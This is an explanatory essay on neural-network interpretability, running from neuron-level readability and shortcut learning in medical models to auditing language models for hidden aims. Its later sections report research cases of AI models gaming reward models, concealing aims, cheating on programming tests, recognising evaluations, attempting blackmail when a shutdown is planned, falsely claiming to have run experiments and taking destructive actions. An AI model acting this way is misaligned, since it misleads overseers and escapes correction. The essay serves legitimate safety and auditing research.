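The 90% figure is for a newer model, and it counts poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. A neuron can have one role when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative, and both poles would still count as readable. If 90% of poles had one role and the two sides were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single role on each side.

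Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds strongly to the ship, but more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In the same audit, about 7% of poles had two related functions, and 2% to 4% could not yet be explained. The newsletter thezvi called the work an important update, but agreed that the 1.7% and 90% figures were not directly comparable.

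Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in the history of science.

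Cammarata answers the point about definitions by saying that the threshold matters less than why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for testing superposition, because related meanings are not the arbitrary packing that the hypothesis describes. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know which of several related things a neuron is doing on a particular input.

### Testing the descriptions

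Testing what people can do with a description of a neuron is a better way to settle the matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, reports tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with published weights. The group, which includes Cammarata, also works at Goodfire.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, for example, the typical probability it gave to the correct token would have fallen from about 13.5% to 12.8%. On average, then, the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations, which makes it less worrying that descriptions fit weak ones poorly. Weak activations could still have a large effect on a few rare inputs.

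AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because if a neuron responds to Colorado, most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. It would be harder to distinguish passages about Colorado from passages about Utah.

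The most demanding test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had simulated from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection, which is hard to do with a description that only fits the examples already seen.

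*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's running list of numbers. A neuron always adds the same pattern, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Its output showed the connection, since it was adding "John" each time.

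Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a percentage of occasions rather than neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons are generally related to the fact.

In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, readable neurons chosen by their meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

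All these results also depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the methods tested on gibberish, on patterns invented for the test, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Reading a model's internals is most valuable when its behaviour is unexpected, and descriptions based on ordinary text may fail in those cases. The post also suggests that, at a minimum, a description of the internals should help people predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would.

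### Ruling out findings from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of mistake in research on neural networks. Many methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, produce plausible findings even when the network's weights are random and it has learned nothing.

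A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. To look for sentiment, a researcher runs film reviews through the network, records the activations, and trains the probe to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. If the probe succeeds on new reviews, this suggests but does not prove that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many copies of the network with random weights, and then calculate:

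*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, *p* is about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 copies. A low *p* means a network that had learned nothing would rarely give such a good result.

In this test on BERT, an older language model, sentiment probes did much better than guessing on every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Random layers scramble a review but preserve the differences between its words, so a probe can still learn which patterns go with "dreadful" and which with "wonderful". The probes' success therefore shows only that the reviews contain sentiment. BERT may well represent sentiment too, but this experiment can't establish that.

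Some findings survive comparison with randomised layers. In Pythia-160m, another small language model, researchers used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of this information was already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. When the researchers kept those embeddings and randomised the later layers, probes explained about 38% of the variation in location at the last layer. Probes did clearly better on the trained model's final layers, so training had added something there.

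The neuron results need the same check. A neuron in a random network also responds to some texts more than others, and these may well share a word. Researchers could give the same agents neurons from trained and randomised copies of Qwen, without saying which is which, and compare how many get a convincing description. If 60% of the random neurons seemed to have one main function, 90% for the trained ones would be much less impressive. Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with random directions inside the trained model, but that addresses the separate question of whether neurons are better units to study than arbitrary mixtures of them.

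Even when a finding passes this test, other explanations may fit equally well. Suppose an input of 0 or 1 is copied to two units, A and B, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off one unit, the other still gives the right output, so either unit can look like the whole explanation. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher has to set one unit to a value it would not normally have. With an input of 0, forcing A to 1 makes the output 1, which can't happen if only B matters. Forcing B to 1 has the same effect, so both units matter.

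The intervention to try is obvious in this example. But large networks often have backup routes that operate only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions for them as an open problem.

### How much people can read so far

For some language models with tens of billions of weights, researchers can now describe many neurons well enough to predict when they will respond strongly to ordinary text, and to replace much of what they contribute. This is far more than the results of 2023 suggested was possible, but still a long way from a faithful account of a whole network. Measuring fidelity as Craven and Shavlik did for TREPAN would mean replacing all the neurons at once with simulations based on their descriptions, and counting how often the model still gave the same answer. The 73% from Tigges and colleagues is for replacing neurons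 one at a time, and small errors in thousands of neurons could add up.

Some of what a network represents is also hard to see in single neurons. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes how days of the week lie on a loop in the space of activations, and years along a curve. A person could describe every neuron involved and still miss the loop. Other methods read only part of the processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) picks out concepts that a model is ready to put into words, but finds much more automatic processing underneath.

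How much the gaps matter depends on why someone is reading the network. A biologist who finds a promising pattern in a model can test it in a laboratory, even if the rest of the model is not understood. An auditor with an incomplete reading may find a hidden aim, but can't show that there is none. In a model with a million neurons, explaining 97% of them would still leave 30,000 unexplained. Even the explained neurons could be a problem. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that neurons that look harmless separately, such as one for pointed objects and one for socks, could together be part of a dangerous plan.

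## Confidence: what inspection adds to a good test score

A hospital choosing a diagnostic network will usually know how accurate it was on test cases held back from training. If that score is high, it is fair to ask why anyone should also need to see what the network has learned. Craven put validation first on the list of reasons for comprehensibility, but gave it only three sentences. The full argument needs four premises:

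- The test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they share its faults.
- A network can therefore score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the available data but fails, or does harm, in use.
- The shortcut is part of what the network has learned, so someone who inspects the network can see it.
- A person who sees it and knows the subject can recognise that it is wrong.

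If all four are true, inspection can give people grounds for confidence that a test score can't.

A tidy explanation can make people trust a dangerous system, so confidence needs grounds beyond a feeling of trust. Inspection justifies confidence only if it would probably have found a serious fault if there had been one. It must therefore sometimes lead people to reject a system, as it did in the best-known example.

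### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), they compared eight models that predicted which patients would die. They had the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, with 46 variables for each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died.

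One of the models was a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights. The others included logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each variable a weight, and a program that learned if-then rules. The researchers took the patients each model rated safest and counted how many had died. Among the roughly 30% of patients rated safest by each model, fewer than 1.5% had died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other across the whole range the researchers examined.

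The group had good reason not to use ordinary accuracy. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that one set of rules reached 89.9% accuracy by calling almost everybody low risk. The doctors wanted at least 99% of "low-risk" patients to survive. A set of rules that met this standard was only 44.6% accurate, because it classed most survivors as high risk.

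Another problem was that every patient in the records had been in hospital, so any model trained on them learned the risk of dying with hospital treatment. Choosing a better score could not solve this. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption they needed, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

This assumption fails for patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule-learning program found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications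 Such As Health Care* (2017) that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get help faster. If doctors sent these patients home as "low risk", the patients would lose the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when given intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk matches the test data perfectly. Testing it on ten times as many patients from the same hospitals would only confirm the figure. The 20% appears nowhere in the records, because these patients didn't stay at home.

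The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network for use on patients. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but people could see the weight for asthma and change it. The researchers could have repaired the network too, such as by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

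The decision had a cost in accuracy. Caruana and colleagues measure this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one of the project's datasets, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients the difference was much smaller, and by 2015 a readable model had closed it:

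| Model | AUC on the 14,199 patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs of variables | 0.858 |
| Neural network from the 1990s | about 0.86 |

### Nobody saw the rule in the network

The asthma rule came from a model that people could read. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural network had learned the rule too, because it was trained on the same data and was more accurate. In their 2015 paper they wrote that it "certainly" had, and in 2017 Caruana said he was "pretty sure". The inference is reasonable, but neither account describes anyone checking the network for the rule.

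They could have checked without looking inside the network, by changing the asthma variable and running the network again, as an investigator could with COMPAS. But nobody would think to test asthma in particular without already suspecting a problem, and in this case they came to suspect one through inspection.

A readable model can also miss patterns that a network has learned from the same data. When Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on the old records, the curves showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original researchers had not noticed the last two. If they had repaired the network for asthma alone and used it, patients with chest pain might still have been in danger. This supports the decision to drop the network, although nobody has shown that the network had learned these patterns either.

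The curves also revealed an oddity in the data. About 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. The database used zero for both normal and missing values. Cooper and colleagues had mentioned this in a note under a table in 1997, so in this case people could have learned it from the documentation.

Deleting the variable behind a dangerous pattern may not remove the pattern. Without the asthma variable, a model could pick up some of the same pattern from related variables, such as wheezing. Caruana recommends keeping asthma in the data, so that its effect stays visible, and then editing the model. Weld and Bansal suggest adding a variable instead, such as whether a lung specialist has recently seen the patient, so that the model can separate the effect of asthma from the effect of prompt care.

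An edited model would probably do slightly worse on the test data, where asthmatic patients did have a low death rate. Someone choosing between the two versions by test score would then pick the more dangerous one.

### X-ray models that failed at other hospitals

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answers from the wrong evidence. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes such models as common in medicine and says that scarce data and differences in equipment make the problem worse.

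During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that such systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. This can easily happen if the X-rays of infected patients come from some hospitals and the rest come from others. Anything that differs between the hospitals, such as the lettering on the image, then helps to predict the diagnosis, and it helps just as much on test images from the same hospitals.

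According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team built and audited hundreds of models. They first tested the models on new datasets, where performance dropped, and then looked for the shortcuts. The lower test scores were the first sign of a problem, and inspection helped to explain it. Inspection is therefore not the only way to reveal a shortcut.

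But testing the pneumonia models at another hospital would probably not have helped. The records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and there is no reason to think that another one would have treated asthma less seriously. Outside data can expose a shortcut that works in one place and fails in another, but not one that works everywhere and fails only once doctors start following the model's advice.

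One of the faulty X-ray models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals. The Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, reported that it was unclear whether anyone had used it for patient care or only for research. Clinical use was probably rare, since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

The pneumonia researchers could read through a list of rules until one looked odd. An image network has no such list, so people rely on explanation tools, which need to work for someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data to test whether the tools do. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who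 had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They needed to be sure that a network really used the shortcut. To find out, they took images that the network had not put in the tagged class, added the tag, and calculated:

spurious score = (images that the network now puts in the tagged class) ÷ (all images tried)

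If the score was above 0.85, they treated the network as faulty. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for all three shortcuts.

The group tried three kinds of tool. Attribution maps highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer. Concept tests measure how far the answer depends on a concept the user chose in advance. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

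If an image contained the tag, the attribution maps usually highlighted it. But someone who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. To simulate this, the group compared maps from faulty and normal networks on untagged hand X-rays, using a scale on which identical maps score 1. Three of the four mapping methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, and the fourth gave 0.75. The lower scores mean that many of the maps differed, but in practice an engineer has only one network and no normal one to compare it with, and nothing in the maps points to a missing tag.

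The maps also raised false alarms. When a normal network was given a tagged image, the maps tended to highlight the tag even though the network hardly used it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. Attribution maps and concept tests both performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

In a further experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Their median ratings for the faulty networks were:

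| Explanation shown | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only the group given both a warning and the concept test rejected the faulty network. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a 3, so their caution was not a response to the fault, and the explanation did not help them judge when confidence was justified.

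*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason for hope. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation tools when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. But even if an explanation contains evidence of a shortcut, a person may not notice it.

People can't see some shortcuts even in the original images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) explains that networks can predict race from several kinds of medical image in which experts see no sign of it. The same researchers had earlier found that networks for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans used cues to sex and race. They checked whether attribution maps for the disease lined up with maps for sex and race. This check doesn't require anyone to see the cue, but the researchers had to think of testing for sex and race first.

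### Using a network's own features as a list of suspects

A newer approach uses the network's internal features to suggest what might be wrong. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests it on diagnosing pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease.

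The group chose 1,152 training images that let the network rely entirely on the drain to predict the diagnosis. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. If they had chosen the test images in the same way, a network that only detected drains could have scored 100%. Instead, they tested on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of having or not having a collapsed lung and a drain. The lowest accuracy for any combination was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on a balanced set of images.

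To look for the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the underlying image network. From its 12,288 features, they took the 120 that best separated images with a collapsed lung from those without. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then described each feature and rated how likely it was to be a misleading cue. Claude had no labels showing which images contained drains, but it identified features for drains, heart monitor leads, printed text and image borders. When the researchers trained the final layer to depend less on such features, the worst group's accuracy rose to about the level reached with balanced data, and in several cases exceeded it.

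This is much closer to finding an unsuspected shortcut than anything Adebayo and colleagues tested, but the task was still easier than a real search. The researchers had built the shortcut, and they told Claude to look for medical equipment as well as other irrelevant cues. They also used labels for the drains to choose the training settings. With only 25 patients in each group, the accuracy figures are uncertain by roughly ten percentage points, and 56% would be a poor result for a diagnosis with two possible answers. A harder test would give the method to people who did not know whether the training data contained a shortcut, or which one.

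### Telling a fault from a fact

People who see a surprising pattern still have to decide whether it is wrong. In the additive model for pneumonia, the risk of death jumps at about age 86 and drops above 100. Caruana and colleagues think the drop probably isn't real, because the records include very few people that old. Weld and Bansal suggest that it may reflect more aggressive care for patients who reach 100. People can easily invent a story like this for almost any bump in a curve, so they could mistake noise for a medical fact or explain away a real fault. Training the model again on a different sample would help show whether a bump is real, as Caruana and colleagues suggest for the jump at 86.

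Whether a pattern is a fault can also depend on what people use the model for. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting its costs would want to know that asthmatic patients with pneumonia rarely die. The pattern becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who needs treatment. The doctors could see the danger because they knew how hospitals treated these patients, which the model's variables did not include. Someone who could read every rule in the model but knew nothing about pneumonia care might have mistaken the pattern for a discovery.

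### Whether good trials would be enough

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that medicine has never required this sort of understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have good reason to use these drugs because there is evidence that they help patients, whereas plausible theories about how treatments work have often been wrong. London would therefore prioritise carefully testing a system for a particular use over being able to explain it. The competing stories about 100-year-olds slightly support this view.

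In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified or fair decisions, and can often reach those goals without it. They can measure how reliable a system is, compare its results for different groups, and examine the data that went into it.

The pneumonia case partly supports Krishnan. Anyone who knew that the records covered only hospital patients could have asked which patients received unusual treatment, then tested the network by changing one variable at a time. This is easy with 46 variables, and even checking all 1,035 pairs would be practical. But an X-ray consists of thousands of pixels, and changing a single pixel is uninformative. People can test whether a network relies on chest drains only if they think of that possibility. Reading the network's features could help them think of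 it, so the case for inspection is stronger for images than for tables of meaningful variables.

The comparison with aspirin also sets a higher standard than a test score. Doctors trust a drug because of what happened to patients who took it, whereas the pneumonia network had only made predictions about old records. Cooper and colleagues thought it would be unethical to send patients home or to hospital at random, because some of those sent home would be seriously ill. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that only some had the computer's advice. If those doctors sent more patients home than the others did, and their patients did at least as well, this would be evidence that the advice was useful. London could accept both the higher standard and the proposed trial.

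Even a good trial might miss the problem with asthma. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and that following the advice raises their death rate from 5% to 10% without affecting anyone else. The overall death rate then rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, say from 11% to 11.25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two death rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the trial needs about this many patients:

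*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For the overall death rate, *n* is about 248,000. For asthmatic patients alone it is about 431, and a trial could find that many by enrolling about 8,600 patients per arm. Knowing which patients to watch therefore makes the trial nearly thirty times smaller. Both values of *n* would be higher in practice, because patients who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Anyone who already suspected the asthma rule should fix the model before trying it on patients.

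A trial also covers only the circumstances in which it was run. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, but a network's accuracy may depend on local conditions, such as how quickly asthmatic patients reach intensive care or which scanner takes the picture. If those conditions change, a good result from an earlier trial may no longer apply. People who know what the network relies on are more likely to spot which changes matter.

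Inspection can't replace a trial. Someone who has seen the asthma rule knows that the model's weight for asthma is wrong for deciding who can go home, but they don't know the right weight, because the records don't show what happens to asthmatic patients who are treated at home. Cooper and colleagues planned to build their next models from a study that included patients treated at home.

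## Confidence in language models: looking for hidden aims

The pneumonia model used 46 facts about a patient to estimate one risk, so the researchers could at least collect test cases of the right kind. No set of test cases can cover every use of a language model, because people use the same model to draft contracts, give medical advice and run commands on a company's computers, and they will ask for things its developer never thought of.

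A language model can also respond to the test itself. The asthma rule would have given the same answer in a hospital as it gave on old records, but a language model reads whatever its testers write, and contrived stories are often easy to spot. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this model, which Anthropic released in 2025, challenged its testers or refused to continue about 13% of the time. Anthropic found that the model generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. The company decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained that the model had often written that it was being tested, so its behaviour might not be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025).

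The case for inspection therefore also depends on the premise that aims or beliefs that don't show in a model's behaviour do show in its activations, in a form that people can find. An aim here means a tendency to act towards some result in many different situations, whether or not the model wants anything as a person does. Nobody can check the premise on a model whose aims are unknown, so researchers deliberately give a model a hidden aim and see whether other people can find it.

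### A model that aimed to please its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models using reward models, networks that score answers by what people seem to prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and the hidden aim was to exploit those mistakes.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, who later studied the same model, Marks and colleagues trained it to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to cater to these biases and to hide this from users. Someone who asked for a banana bread recipe might find chocolate in it. The model also catered to biases it had only read about, which suggests a general aim rather than separate habits. A single strange recipe looks like a matter of taste,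 so an auditor had to find the reason behind many small oddities.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams used features from a sparse autoencoder, prompts designed to reveal the aim, and searches of the training data.

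This shows that auditors can find a hidden aim, but not that they succeeded because they read the model's internals. The winning teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the biases. Only four teams took part, and none could repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Researchers can start an AI investigator afresh as often as they like. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

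The group taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, either with conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method gave them examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. Using every combination of behaviour and methods produced 56 models.

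The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The group repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
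| Chat and continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat and messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat and activations altered to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools question the model in unusual ways and don't use its internals. A second AI model writes a wide variety of prompts for them. Without those prompts, the three tools did no better than simply chatting with the model.

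Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. On models with the stricter training, these tools lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

Extra evidence can make an investigator perform worse because some of it is misleading. When the group altered activations to encourage honesty, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The investigator also missed good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles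 and code. Similarly, Adebayo and colleagues found that people did not always reject a faulty image network after seeing an explanation of it.

The autoencoder helped a great deal in one case, where a model was biased against AI regulation. Chat alone exposed the bias in one run out of 16, and the autoencoder's features about AI governance raised this to eight. But two of the questioning tools each exposed it in 15 runs.

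Varied questioning clearly beat reading the internals on this benchmark, but the same result may not hold for every hidden aim. Continuing plain text worked more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, probably because it led them to reproduce those documents, which describe the behaviour outright. An aim that arose by accident might have no such description to recover. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game in which questioning from outside was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

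The investigator was also a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of information from the internals. But fine-tuning for one narrow behaviour leaves unusually readable traces in the activations. An aim that developed gradually throughout training could be harder to read than any in AuditBench.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, is meant to turn activations directly into words. After a language model's layers have updated the list of numbers for a token, a final step converts the list into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this final step partway through the layers to see which words come out. It works fairly well near the end of the model but often gives nonsense earlier, because the list is not yet in the form the final step needs.

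The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers usually do to the list. If someone raises one number slightly at a middle layer, the numbers in the final list change too, both at the current token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of all these slopes. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it at many positions in 1,000 texts and took the average:

*J* = average of ∂**h**_final / ∂**h**

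word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J***h**))

Here **h** is the list at the middle layer and *W* holds the weights of the model's final step. The function norm rescales the list, and softmax turns the results into positive scores that add up to 1.

Suppose the list has only two numbers, and the final step scores "recipe" by the first and "fake" by the second. If the list is (2, 1) at a middle layer, the logit lens puts "recipe" first. But if the later layers usually turn each unit of the first number into (0, 1.5) and each unit of the second into (1, 0), then *J***h** is 2 × (0, 1.5) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 3), and "fake" comes first.

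The average matters because a single text would mix what a representation generally disposes the model to say with what that text requires next. After averaging, the lens can pick up words that the model never writes.

The group also checked that the model uses the information the lens finds. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. An ordinary probe can't show this, since it may find information that the model carries but never uses.

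They then applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to seek high scores from reward models. Even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words as the model began its answer. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The group also checked the trained model with the logit lens in two cases, and found neither word in either. This is good evidence for the extra premise, because the aim left a trace even when the model's behaviour was ordinary. But the group already knew the aim. An auditor who didn't would see the two words in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and would have to work out that they mattered.

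It can also be hard to tell whether words in the lens reflect a model's aim or just a topic it has read about. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" when someone asked the model for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers. These words had already appeared after the model trained on documents about cheating, before it practised cheating in reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect what it had read. But they became stronger with practice, which fits better with a tendency to cheat.

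### Removing the signs of a test

In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model works as an email assistant. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and that the executive is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 words and fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the model's activations. After this, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%).

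If the runs were independent, 180 without a single attempt would put the true rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to a model that treats the situation as a test, and real users need to know how the model behaves when it does not. The 7% rate in the altered runs does not predict behavior in real use either, because nothing in real use deletes directions from a model's activations. In the large majority of those runs the model still refused, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

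### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5, which describes how the company tested the model, included a similar experiment with sparse autoencoder features. According to Transformer, features for things such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. Suppressing them increased bad behaviour in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as earlier ones. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made the model's ethical principles more prominent, rather than prompting it to fool anyone, but the company could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

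Later models also represent tests internally without mentioning them. *Section 4a*, from published notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports this in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

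The most detailed recent account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in words. An investigator built on Claude searched transcripts for places where these descriptions went beyond what the model had written, and people reviewed the results.

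In one transcript, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It handled this well, encouraging the user to see a therapist and declining to make major decisions for them. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions repeatedly referred to the conversation as a scored exercise, in one place as a "reward-model scoring example". In another transcript, the model wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code in that session. The descriptions at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

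Anyone who knew that the model could not run code could tell that the second report was false. The internal reading adds evidence about why, since the model apparently had the information that no test had taken place. Other cases point towards a more innocent explanation. Sometimes the model took an important action that the user had not requested, while internally representing the user as having approved it. A developer would want to fix the false report by training the model to be more honest, and the unrequested actions by helping it keep track of what people have agreed to.

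The same kind of evidence can also help explain recklessness. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5 took destructive actions to complete a user's task, its internals indicated that the actions were against the rules. Stating the rules more clearly would therefore probably not have solved the problem.

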